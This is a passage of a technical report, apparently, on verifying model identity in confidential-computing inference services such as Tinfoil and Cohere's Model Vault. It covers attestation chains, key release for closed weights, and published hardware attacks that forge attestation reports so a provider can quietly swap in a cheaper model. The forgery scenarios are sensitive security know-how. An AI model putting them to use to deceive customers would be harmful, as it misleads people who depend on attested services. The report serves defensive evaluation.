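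The model runs on GPUs, which the CPU does not measure. Tinfoil's startup code therefore requests a separate attestation from each NVIDIA GPU and stops the machine from starting if a GPU is not in its protected mode. The hospital's software relies on the measured startup code for this check, so it does not have to examine the GPUs separately. Because dm-verity checks only reads from disk, the hardware's isolation has to keep the weights unchanged once they are in GPU memory.

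### What the hospital's software checks

The hospital connects through Tinfoil's SDK, a library that its own programs call. Before the SDK sends a doctor's notes, it goes through these steps:

1. It fetches the attestation report and checks the signature against the CPU maker's root certificate, a copy of which is built into the SDK.
2. It fetches the expected measurements for the published release. GitHub's servers compute these from the public configuration and code, and the signed result goes into Sigstore's public log.
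3. It compares the reported measurements with the expected ones.
4. It opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server's public key is the one in the attestation report. The machine generated that key pair itself, and the private half never leaves its protected memory.

If any step fails, the SDK sends nothing. The last step prevents the provider from showing the hospital a genuine attestation from one machine while answering from another.

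None of these steps hashes the weights. The measurement covers the root indirectly, so anyone who wants to know which weights it stands for has to open that release's configuration file and rebuild the root. The hospital can do this once per release and rely on the SDK for each connection.

These checks run only if the hospital uses the SDK. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, requests sent directly to the web API still reach the TEE but skip the checks. A hospital that simply replaced another provider's address with Tinfoil's in its existing software would again have to trust the provider, at least when it sent the request.

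The checks also provide proof only to the hospital. Both ends of an encrypted web connection hold the same session keys, so a recording of the traffic would not prove to a regulator that the TEE wrote a particular summary. Each Tinfoil machine puts a hash of its attestation report into its web certificate, and public logs record the certificate. A regulator who had the report could confirm that such a machine existed, but would need something like Tsyrulnikov's receipt, signed inside the TEE, to connect the machine to the summary.

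### From a model's name to its root

Tinfoil's main service adds a router between the hospital and the model. The router runs in its own TEE, reads the model's name in the request and forwards the request to a machine that serves that model. The SDK connects to the router and verifies only the router, which then verifies the machines that serve the models.

Tinfoil says in its FAQ that the mapping from model names to weights is part of the attestation, so the router cannot silently substitute another model. The architecture documentation describes a looser arrangement. The router's measured code fixes only the GitHub repository for each model name. The router then looks up the latest release in that repository and accepts machines whose measurements match it.

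If Tinfoil published a new release that specified the root of the 8-bit weights, the router would therefore presumably start using it under the old model name, and the hospital's SDK would accept it. This would be a poor way to cheat, because the release and its measurements would be in public records that the company cannot quietly rewrite. But Tinfoil could also make such a change openly and for a good reason, such as fixing a bug, and a hospital that never checked the records would not know that its model had changed.

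The router publishes a list of the release and expected measurement for each model name, and each response includes the name of the machine that produced it. If the hospital stores the list and the machine name with every summary, it can later work out which release was in use. It should also name a model in each request, because the router chooses one under the "auto" setting.

Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets a client accept only a chosen release. This would also pin the root for a customer who connects directly to a model's machine. For a customer who goes through the router, it appears to pin only the router's release, because the router still looks up the model's release.

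### What Modelwrap and the TEE cost

Tinfoil reports that its tool took 4 minutes 5 seconds to prepare the 183 GB GPT-OSS-120B and 13 minutes 25 seconds to prepare the 554 GB Kimi K2. Both rates are about 0.7 GB per second, so the hospital's model should take between three and four minutes on similar hardware. Each version needs to be prepared only once.

Tinfoil also measured the worst case, loading from a fast disk with no data already in memory. Verification made loading take about 80 percent longer. The delay occurs only when the server starts and does not slow inference. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these disk reads by roughly 35 percent. All of these figures are the company's own.

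Cai and colleagues measured the TEE's own overhead by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without protection.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |

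Cai and colleagues consider the last row the most important for providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. A loss of 3 percent is small compared with the computation needed to rerun answers. But it may not carry over to the hospital's model, because the experiment used only one GPU. At 16 bits, that model needs at least two, which have to exchange data constantly.

### Measured code can still do the wrong thing

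Attestation identifies the code, but someone still has to read it to know what it does. The configuration file contains the command that starts vLLM, including the path to the weights and the name to serve them under. If that command also made vLLM convert the weights to 8 bits on loading, neither dm-verity nor a file scan would detect it.

The hospital is better able to check the setting here than with an ordinary provider, because the setting would appear in a public file whose hash the CPU has measured. But someone at the hospital has to read the file. The same is true of a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), which Tinfoil mentions as another change a provider might make without telling customers.

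Reading the configuration isn't always enough. Tinfoil also rents TEEs to companies that want to run their own services. These companies must publish the configuration file, but they can keep the program named in it private. If the hospital used such a service, it could confirm that the program hadn't changed, but it couldn't tell whether the program adds a hidden system prompt or sends some requests to another model.

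Even when the source code is public, the log entry shows only which program GitHub's servers built, not whether it matches the source. An auditor can check this by rebuilding the machine image from the source, which Tinfoil designed to come out identical byte for byte. Until somebody does, the hospital is also trusting GitHub's build servers.

### The client comes from the same company

Tinfoil's SDK runs on the customer's machine and does all the checks there to decide whether the company's servers can be trusted. It uses no outside attestation service, because Tinfoil considers such a service one more party to trust. But this means that Tinfoil supplies both the servers and the program that checks them.

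The arrangement is only partly circular, because the SDK's source code is public, the signatures it checks come from the chip maker and Sigstore, and the hospital can have others review the code or write a replacement. The hospital should also control when it installs updates. Tinfoil argues that a version altered under legal pressure would be visible in the public record of software packages, but this helps only if someone examines the new version before the hospital runs it.

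Accidental flaws are probably a more common problem than deliberate ones. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* examined a comparable open-source system for running software in Intel's TEEs. Its findings included incomplete checks for debug mode, which can open a TEE to outside inspection, and a verification library that did not check whether certificates had been revoked. These findings concern dstack, not Tinfoil, but errors of this kind can make a client accept evidence it should reject.

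The hospital also trusts the hardware makers, AMD or Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. Tinfoil acknowledges that researchers with physical access to machines have extracted keys from AMD's technology and forged attestations for Intel's.

### Rebuilding the root of a public model

Anyone can check the root of an open-weight model. The hospital, or an auditor it hires, runs Modelwrap on the commit named in the configuration file and compares the result with the root given there. A match means the machine can read only those weights from that disk.

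The comparison requires the right tool as well as the right files. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) explains that the program mixes a value derived from the model's name and version into the hashes. Identical files under another name therefore give a different root, and the root cannot be compared with the ordinary file hashes listed by Trustfall Lite or a publisher's manifest. The root also depends on the layout of the disk image, so Tinfoil numbers each layout and keeps its specification fixed to let an auditor reproduce an old root years later.

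A matching root ties the machine to a Hugging Face commit. The steps Tinfoil describes don't include checking a publisher's signature, so the hospital has to trust that Hugging Face showed it the developer's real repository and that nobody had taken over the developer's account. Model signing, which Tinfoil found insufficient on its own, would help here. The hospital could check the developer's signature on the downloaded files just before rebuilding the root, and dm-verity would protect the files from then on.

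### What a root shows about private weights

A company that trained or fine-tuned its own model can use Modelwrap without publishing the weights. It builds the image itself, and the root still appears in the configuration file. It can also encrypt the image and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation, which hides the weights from Tinfoil.

The customer can then see whether the root has changed, but doesn't have the files needed to rebuild it. Cai and colleagues propose the same standard for private models. They treat the model's name as an alias for one set of weights, and consider the service sound if the name always maps to the same hash.

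If the hospital tested a private model in March and recorded its root, an unchanged root in October means the March results still apply to the weights being loaded. Ferrara's argument about evaluations requires this assurance, which OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` could not provide. If the root changes, the hospital knows it should test again, but it can't tell whether the owner fixed a typo in a settings file or replaced the whole model.

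A constant root is not evidence that the weights are what the owner claims. As with any commitment to closed weights, the owner could have used an 8-bit version from the start, or even be selling a free public model as its own work. If the hospital suspected this, it could compute the public model's root, but the roots would differ if the owner had packed the files under another name. To learn which weights a private root represents, the hospital must rely on someone who has had access to the weights and recomputed the root from them.

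## Closed weights in a trusted execution environment, and who checks the evidence

Only the company that owns a closed model can recompute the root hash of its weights, so the hospital can't do this itself as it could with an open model. The hospital can still use evidence from the trusted execution environment to check which hardware and software handle its requests. How much it learns depends on who appraises that evidence and who supplies the expected values.

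Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched a service of this kind, Model Vault Encrypted, on 16 September 2026. It gives each customer a dedicated deployment in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel CPU, with an NVIDIA GPU in protected mode. Cohere designed it to keep prompts and answers secret from the cloud provider and Cohere itself, so most of its guarantees concern confidentiality. Suppose the hospital uses it to run a Cohere model customised for discharge summaries.

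### Cohere's list of trusted parties

Cohere's *Security Model* contains two lists, which the table condenses.

| Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|
| The AMD or Intel CPU and its firmware | Cohere |
| The NVIDIA GPU and its firmware | The cloud provider |
| Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service (a service that appraises evidence and signs the result) | Kubernetes, the software that schedules the machines |
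| The process that builds the virtual machine's image and registers its measurements | The load balancer and the network |
| The programs inside the virtual machine and the policy that limits what may run there | The component that creates the virtual machine |
| The customer's own environment | |

Cohere also lists the risks that remain. Attackers may infer secrets from side channels such as timing, or probe a chip in their possession. Observers can see traffic patterns, including which model a customer calls. The machines' operator can also switch them off.

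Cohere is in the right-hand column because its staff can't read the protected memory, so the hospital doesn't have to trust it as the operator. But Cohere also wrote most of the software in the left-hand column, and the hospital has to trust it as the author unless somebody inspects the code.

It is unclear whether outsiders can check the measurements themselves. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the virtual machine's image, the container policy and the inference software as open source and reproducibly built, so that an outsider can rebuild them and compare the measurements. But Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported at the launch that Cohere plans to make the full serving stack open source, which implies that it had not finished doing so. The "full serving stack" may include parts that the documentation doesn't cover, or Cohere may have documented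 its plan before carrying it out.

Cohere's signed policies, which it says it publishes in a public repository called Integritee, would not settle this, because they list the expected hashes and a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. The hospital should treat the stack as closed until it, or an auditor it trusts, has rebuilt the image from published source code and obtained the same measurements.

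### Background check: the customer's software appraises the evidence

The hospital must send its requests to the vault through the Cohere OHTTP proxy, a program that runs in the hospital's own environment. The proxy checks the vault's evidence and encrypts each request. OHTTP (Oblivious HTTP) lets the load balancer pass on a request without being able to read it.

If the vault runs on an AMD CPU, the proxy uses what the IETF's attestation architecture calls the background-check model. It works like an employer who contacts a job applicant's referees directly:

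1. The proxy sends the vault a nonce.
2. The vault returns raw evidence that includes the nonce and a public encryption key. The private key stays inside the TEE.
3. The proxy checks the CPU evidence against AMD's certificates. For the GPU, it relies on NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and signs a verdict.
4. The proxy compares the results with Cohere's policy of approved measurements. It installs a policy release only if a Sigstore signature ties the release to Cohere's publishing process.
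5. If everything matches, the proxy encrypts the doctor's notes with the vault's public key and sends them.

NVIDIA is the only outside verifier on this path, as Cohere says, but Microsoft helps produce the evidence. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the AMD vaults run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the AMD chip's launch measurement covers a layer of Azure firmware. That firmware runs a virtual security chip, which records the hashes of the kernel, its command line and the container policy. The hospital therefore relies on the cloud provider's firmware to record the rest of the software correctly, even though the cloud provider is on the list of untrusted parties.

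The evidence shows that this firmware is an approved version, so the cloud provider can't change it unnoticed. But Cohere acknowledges that some of the cloud platform's low-level components are closed source, so outsiders can't inspect them.

The hospital also depends on the proxy, which Cohere wrote. Cohere says the proxy's source code is open for inspection, and advises customers to pin the version they run so that it updates only when they choose. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* also describes a hosted version for demonstrations. Cohere warns that customers who use it have to trust the company with that layer, because the checker runs on Cohere's side. It gives a similar warning about the green shield in its web app, which nothing ties to the customer's actual connection.

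### Passport: Intel appraises the evidence

On an Intel CPU, the vault uses the passport model, named for the way a traveller shows a border guard a passport instead of the documents that the passport office examined. The vault sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which challenges it with a nonce, appraises the CPU evidence and includes the result of NVIDIA's GPU check. If everything matches the policy registered with the service, Intel issues a signed token. The vault sends this token to the hospital's proxy, which checks Intel's signature, the policy and the link to the vault's encryption key.

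On this path, the proxy never challenges the vault itself. It relies on Intel having done so recently, since each token is valid for only a few minutes. Kerner thought it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy verifies the vault in each session and again whenever it refreshes the encryption key, and its Python version also supplies an attestation certificate with every response.

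| | Background check (AMD) | Passport (Intel) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appraises the CPU evidence | The proxy on the hospital's machine | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who checks the GPU | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's service |
| How the proxy knows the evidence is recent | It sends its own nonce | The token expires within minutes |
| Who signs the result | The proxy, with a temporary key | Intel |
| Companies trusted besides Cohere | AMD, NVIDIA, Microsoft | Intel, NVIDIA, and possibly the cloud provider for closed components |

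The list of trusted components in the *Security Model* leaves out NVIDIA's service, although Cohere says elsewhere that both paths use it. The list also includes Intel's service, which an AMD customer doesn't need.

The background check requires less trust in outsiders, but it leaves the hospital with weaker evidence for a regulator. Cohere notes that a third party can't verify the AMD token afterwards, because a temporary key inside the customer's proxy signed it. The regulator would have to trust the hospital's claim that the proxy was genuine. Intel's signature comes from outside the hospital, so the regulator could check it.

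Even the Intel token has limited value in a dispute over one summary. It identifies the environment, the policy and the time of the check, but Cohere doesn't describe it as covering the text of the request or response. The hospital could presumably present a genuine token with a summary that another model wrote. A receipt signed inside the TEE, like Tsyrulnikov's, would prevent this.

### When the chip maker is also the appraiser

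Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls Intel Trust Authority an independent attestation service. It is independent of Cohere, which matters most if the hospital suspects Cohere, but not of Intel, which made the CPU.

The hospital already has to trust Intel's chip, so the passport adds no new company to trust, but it does add a service and a key. Someone who stole the key that signs Intel's tokens could approve a machine that had no TEE, without breaking any chip. One court order to Intel, or one dishonest employee with enough access, might also be able to affect both the hardware's certificates and the verdict on them.

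Intel's token also indicates whether the firmware on Intel's own CPU has the latest security fixes. Cohere treats "out of date" as a warning that customers should review, not as a failure. Intel has a commercial reason to play down flaws in its chips that an appraiser with no chips to sell would not have. Nothing in Cohere's documentation suggests that Intel has played down any flaws.

Intel offers a partial remedy called Faithful Verification. The hospital submits a token and receives evidence that every part of the service that issued the token was running unmodified code inside SGX, an older Intel TEE. This would help expose an intruder or a rogue operator who had altered the service. But the evidence comes from Intel's hardware, so it would not reassure a customer who doubted Intel or its chip keys.

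The GPU raises the same issue on both paths, because NVIDIA makes the chip, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them. Intel has a local verifier that can do the comparison without calling NVIDIA's attestation API. The verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so it reduces reliance on NVIDIA's service being available more than it reduces the need to trust NVIDIA.

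An attestation service can also be wrong. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing verifiers need separate code for each type of TEE, and that this code has to read complicated data that an attacker may have written. A bug in the code for one type can compromise the verdicts on all of them. The relying party usually can't influence which code the operator installs.

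In Sadri Sinaki and colleagues' design, the attested machine supplies or identifies the checking code along with its evidence. The verifier runs that code in a sandbox, which limits the damage from a bug, and includes the code's hash in the signed result. The hospital could then decide whether it trusts the code that checked the evidence. For AMD's TEE, this added less than 3 milliseconds of delay when the host accelerated the cryptography. However, the service's operator still holds the key that signs the result, and the design assumes that no attacker controls the verifier.

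The hospital could avoid an outside CPU appraiser if its own software checked the chip's report, as Tinfoil's software does. Cohere uses this arrangement on AMD machines. An Intel customer could ask for the same arrangement, but would then lose the signature that makes the result useful to a regulator.

Apple goes much further in combining these roles in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple makes the server chips, writes the software, runs the service and makes the device that checks the evidence. It publishes the software images and records the measurements of each release in a public log so that outsiders can examine what it runs. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested measurements appear in the log.

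Researchers can therefore inspect Apple's software more easily than most hosted services. But Apple controls both the chips that produce the evidence and the devices that check it, which would make it easier for Apple to run unpublished software secretly. To do the same, Cohere would need a flaw in another company's chip or firmware, that company's help, or a customer who didn't check the proxy.

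### What the vault's evidence says about the model

Cohere's detailed list of what the attestation measures includes the firmware, the kernel, the container policy, the inference software and its configuration, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the model's weights. If Cohere stores the weights inside one of the approved container images, the container policy may indirectly fix which weights are used. If the software loads them from elsewhere, they need an additional binding, like the root hash in Tinfoil's design, and Cohere doesn't describe one.

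Leaving the weights out of the measurement would be normal engineering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside a TEE be a generic loader that contains none of the owner's secrets and can serve many different models. Such a program is easier to audit because it rarely has to change. But the hospital then couldn't tell from the measurement whether Cohere had replaced its customised model with an 8-bit copy.

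The hospital's proxy may also check one machine and get its answer from another. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* explains that machines in a vault share their encryption keys with other machines that have passed attestation, so any of them can answer a request. Every machine must meet the same policy, but if the policy doesn't specify the exact weights, two approved machines could run different versions of the model.

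The hardware limits what the vault can run. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, each model runs on a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, that is enough for fewer than 40 billion weights, because the GPU also needs memory for requests. This rules out larger models but not a cheaper substitute, which is usually smaller than the original.

Cohere also offers open models in its encrypted vaults, including versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. For these, the hospital could compare the vault's answers with those of a reference copy, as it could with any other provider. Since October 2025, Cohere has also signed the Command models it publishes on Hugging Face (Cohere, *Securing AI supply chains*, 2025). But those signatures cover files that people download, and the Command family is not on the list of models for encrypted vaults.

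The vault's secrecy may make such comparisons more reliable. An ordinary provider can recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model. In the vault, Cohere's staff and the software outside the TEE can't read the prompts, so any program that sorted requests by content would have to run inside the TEE, where the attestation covers it. An auditor who had examined the measured code could rule out such sorting. The provider could still use a cheaper model for every request in the vault, but statistical tests are much better at detecting that than an occasional substitution.

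The hospital has no reference copy of a closed model, so it can only compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones. This is easiest for Cohere's embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that search software can compare. They don't choose words at random, so the hospital could save the numbers for a few hundred documents and request them again each month. A different model would give very different numbers, but an 8-bit copy of the same model would give similar ones, and the hospital would have to distinguish that change from ordinary rounding differences.

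The hospital has good evidence about the chips that process its discharge summaries and, if someone has examined the code, about the software. It has only Cohere's word and the results of any statistical tests it can run as evidence that the weights are those of its customised model.

### A closed model on the hospital's own hardware

A hospital may not want patient records to leave the building, even encrypted. The owner of a closed model could then supply the weights to run on the hospital's own servers. The owner would then have reason to distrust the hospital, because its administrators could copy the weights and use them without paying or pass them to someone else.

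NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties that do not trust one another, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the roles the same way.

| Party | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Model owner | Assurance that neither the machine's operator nor the data owner can copy the weights, and that only approved software can decrypt them |
| Data owner | Assurance that neither the model owner nor the operator can read, keep or misuse the prompts and answers |
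| Infrastructure operator | Assurance that the model owner's software won't attack the host machine, and a way to show the others that it can't read their secrets |

The hospital is both the data owner and the infrastructure operator here. It wants to know what the software does with patient records, but it has to run, on its own servers, a program whose memory its administrators can't examine.

The model owner's main protection is to release the decryption key only after attestation. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works as follows:

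1. The owner encrypts the weights and delivers the encrypted file. The decryption key stays in a key service.
2. A program starts inside a TEE on the hospital's server and opens a secure connection to the key service.
3. The program sends an attestation document that contains a new public key. The matching private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The key service checks the document. If the program is an approved one, the service encrypts the decryption key with the public key and sends it back.
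5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The hospital's administrators can see every message that passes through their network, but they can't extract the key. In NVIDIA's version, a Key Broker Service performs the checks, and the model runs in a small virtual machine that separates it from the host. This separation also protects the hospital's server from the owner's program.

The roles are reversed from the hosted service. The hospital's server is now the attester, and the model owner is the relying party, who releases or withholds the key based on the verdict. The owner releases the key once satisfied that the server is running approved software, but the release alone gives the hospital no evidence about the weights.

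### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The most convenient is a cloud provider's own key service, but an attacker who took over the model owner's cloud account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights. An owner that runs the service on its own machine avoids that risk but has to secure the service and check the attestation documents correctly, both of which are difficult. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes this hard.

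If the key service is outside the hospital, the hospital depends on it to restart the model. A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down, so the server would normally have to request the key again after every restart. The model owner could refuse to release it if the hospital's firmware was out of date or the hospital had stopped paying, and the request would also fail if the model owner's key service was offline. NVIDIA says its design doesn't prevent the infrastructure operator from interrupting the service, and here the model owner can interrupt it too.

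OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard way to state the conditions for release. The model owner signs the conditions, and a key broker checks the CPU's attestation against a single-use challenge, as well as the GPU's if the owner requires it. The owner can withdraw access later, but if that only means the broker refuses the next request, a model already in memory would keep running until the server restarted.

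The standard is still a developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration doesn't reproduce that exchange, because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use invented certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works, but not that a particular machine is secure.

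### Who builds the program that sees everything

The program inside the TEE can read both the decrypted weights and the patients' records. If the model owner builds it alone, the hospital can't be sure that it doesn't send the records to the owner, and the owner has the same worry about the weights if the hospital builds it alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that every party be able to audit the source code.

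The parties must also confirm that the running program was built from that code. The cleanest method is for each party to rebuild the program and compare the results, as an auditor can with Tinfoil's machine image. This requires every stage to be reproducible, including the compiler's output, the container and the final TEE image. If that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or adopt a program that an outside project has already built and checked.

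Because the hospital controls the network, it can also block every outgoing connection from the server except the one to the key service. That connection is encrypted, so a malicious program could still use it to send out records. Limiting the amount of data sent over it would help, since a decryption key is much smaller than a year of discharge summaries.

### What the hospital can tell from an encrypted file

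The encrypted weights are on the hospital's own disks, so it can hash the file even though it can't read it. It didn't have this evidence with Cohere's vault. If the hash is the same in October as in March, and the audited program loads only that file, the weights have almost certainly not changed, because decrypting the file with a different key would normally produce an error instead of another working model. A new hash doesn't necessarily mean the weights have changed, since the owner may have encrypted the same weights again.

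The file's size is also informative because encryption barely changes it. If the owner had promised 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, a 70 GB file would be good evidence of compression. But a dishonest owner could pad the smaller file, and the hospital couldn't detect this from the outside. It also can't tell whether the file contains the advertised model.

A regulator would instead worry that the hospital, which can't alter the encrypted weights, could send some of its notes to another model on another server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the model owner log each use of the key service. The hospital doesn't control that log, so the regulator could use it to confirm that an approved machine obtained the key on a certain date. The regulator would again need a receipt signed inside the TEE to connect that machine to the summary that omitted the allergy.

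The log and the receipt are only as reliable as the chip's attestation key. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

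## When the hardware maker's keys or chips fail

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from working servers. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had in some cases extracted keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. TEE.fail was the third such attack on TEEs in about a month, and others followed in 2026.

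### What researchers have broken

Most of these findings concern Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEEs that protect whole virtual machines. Servers with DDR5 memory are newer than those with DDR4.

- The WireTap team took a signing key from SGX, Intel's older TEE, on DDR4 servers with physical access, less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes of work, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company.
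- The Battering RAM team gained access to memory protected by SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers with physical access and a device costing about $50, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.
- The TEE.fail team extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.
- The researchers behind Fabricked, disclosed in April 2026, showed that a cloud host that controls a server's firmware can forge SEV-SNP attestation reports without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware.
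- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, interfered with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD DDR5 servers, and forged attestation evidence on TDX, with control of the server's software, one brief visit to the machine and $159 in parts.
- The researchers behind Mior faked SEV-SNP's signed report with control of the server's BIOS and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), according to Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*.

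### A valid report from an ordinary server

Suppose the hospital's provider claims to run the published 16-bit weights in a TEE, as Tinfoil does. The provider buys one genuine server, extracts its attestation key and serves the 8-bit weights from ordinary machines. When the hospital's software requests evidence, the provider uses the extracted key to sign a report containing the measurements of the published 16-bit release and the public key of one of the ordinary machines.

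A forged attestation report can pass every check. The chip maker's certificate is genuine, the measurements match the public record, and the encrypted connection ends at the machine whose key is in the report. The measurements cover the root hash of the 16-bit weights, but the machine that answers never compares its weights with that hash, so it could be running different weights. TEE.fail describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that received the highest trust status from Intel's verification software.

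The equipment for this cheat also costs much less than a data-centre GPU, and running the hospital's model at 8 bits instead of 16 saves at least one GPU per copy. One stolen key can sign reports for any number of machines, unless somebody notices that the reports all identify the same chip.

A receipt signed inside the TEE, like Tsyrulnikov's, would not help the regulator here, because the provider could create the signing key on an ordinary machine and forge the attestation that ties the key to a TEE.

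Audits that rerun answers on a reference copy don't use the chip's keys, so they still work. A hospital that relies on attestation for an open-weight model could occasionally run Token-DiFR, one such audit, as a second check. With a closed model, the hospital could only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

### From the chip to the client

The chain of evidence for an NVIDIA GPU begins with a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Intel and AMD processors also start from secrets in the chip. The maker certifies a key that depends on those secrets, and that key signs the report about the software, either directly or through another key. The client checks the signatures and certificates against a root certificate it already has.

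The client must also be connected to the machine that the attestation report describes. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a different machine after the client had checked a legitimate one. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media's summary does not mention Tinfoil or Cohere.

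| Link in the chain | What the client concludes from it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's secret and the attestation keys that depend on it | Only a genuine chip could have signed this | WireTap (SGX), TEE.fail (TDX) |
| The maker's certificates | The signing key belongs to a genuine chip | None of these findings |
| The launch measurement | The report describes the software that started | DDRop (TDX) |
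| The signed report | The chip's own security processor wrote it honestly | Fabricked and Mior (SEV-SNP) |
| The isolation of memory | The software is still as the chip measured it | Battering RAM (SGX, SEV-SNP), DDRop (TDX), Mior (SEV-SNP) |
| The connection to the client | The attested machine is the one that answers | Diversion attacks |

When someone steals a chip's key, the maker's certificates remain valid, so forged evidence looks genuine. A thief who obtained the maker's own root key could certify chips that don't exist, but none of these researchers obtained one. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative.

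If the isolation fails, the provider could also cheat by starting the approved software on a genuine machine, obtaining a genuine report and then altering the program in memory. This would be harder than signing a false report, because the service has to keep working after the change.

DDRop is easier to use for substituting a model than for spying on customers. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that they could read another customer's protected memory only in TDX's default mode. But they could forge the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves even in TDX's stronger mode. A dishonest provider needs only to forge the measurement, because it runs the virtual machine that serves the hospital. Customers who enable the stronger mode to protect their records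 therefore don't get the same protection against substitution.

### "Outside our threat model"

Intel and AMD say their threat models, which list the attackers a product is meant to resist, exclude people who can physically tamper with the server.

Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and refers to a 2021 document that set out the limits of its memory encryption. It said some newer processors have a feature that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the later finding extends to processors with DDR5 and leaves its position unchanged. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer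 to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. But companies promote the technology as protection from the cloud provider, who has physical access to every server. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that excluding physical attackers means trusting that provider, and that customers should be able to check this assumption instead of having to make it implicitly.

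The exclusion also doesn't cover every finding. AMD's threat model treats motherboard firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, so SEV-SNP is supposed to resist Fabricked. The same appears to be true of Mior, which relies on the same kind of control.

### Who holds the machine

Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. How reasonable it is to ignore physical attacks depends on who has the server.

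If Cohere serves the hospital from a large cloud such as Microsoft's, Cohere's staff can't open the server, and Microsoft has little to gain from helping Cohere save on GPUs. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and says Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. Several people would have to know about an attack, and any of them could report it. Excluding physical attacks is therefore reasonable here, with two exceptions. When a cloud company sells its own models, the company the customer wants to check also holds the machine. A cloud company could also attack its own servers through firmware, which guards wouldn't prevent.

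De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to gain access. A government is more likely to want the hospital's records than to want the hospital to receive an 8-bit model, so government orders threaten confidentiality much more than model identity.

A small reseller with its own servers can open them whenever it likes, keeps the money it saves by substituting a cheaper model, and may have only a few employees who could notice. The exclusion leaves out the attacker the hospital has most reason to fear. The reseller may also misstate where its servers are. According to the Ritual engineer, someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and obtain a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud, because Google did not sign a statement tying the hardware to its premises.

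**The customer.** A hospital that runs an open-weight model for itself loses little if its chip's keys leak, since it doesn't need attestation to trust its own server. But the regulator can no longer rely on the attested checker described earlier, because the hospital could extract the key and sign any verdict. If the hospital runs a closed model, it could also use a forged attestation report to get the decryption key from the owner's key service, and then copy the weights. Cohere's list of remaining risks includes attackers who probe a chip in their possession, as the hospital could.

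### Firmware updates and fresh attestation

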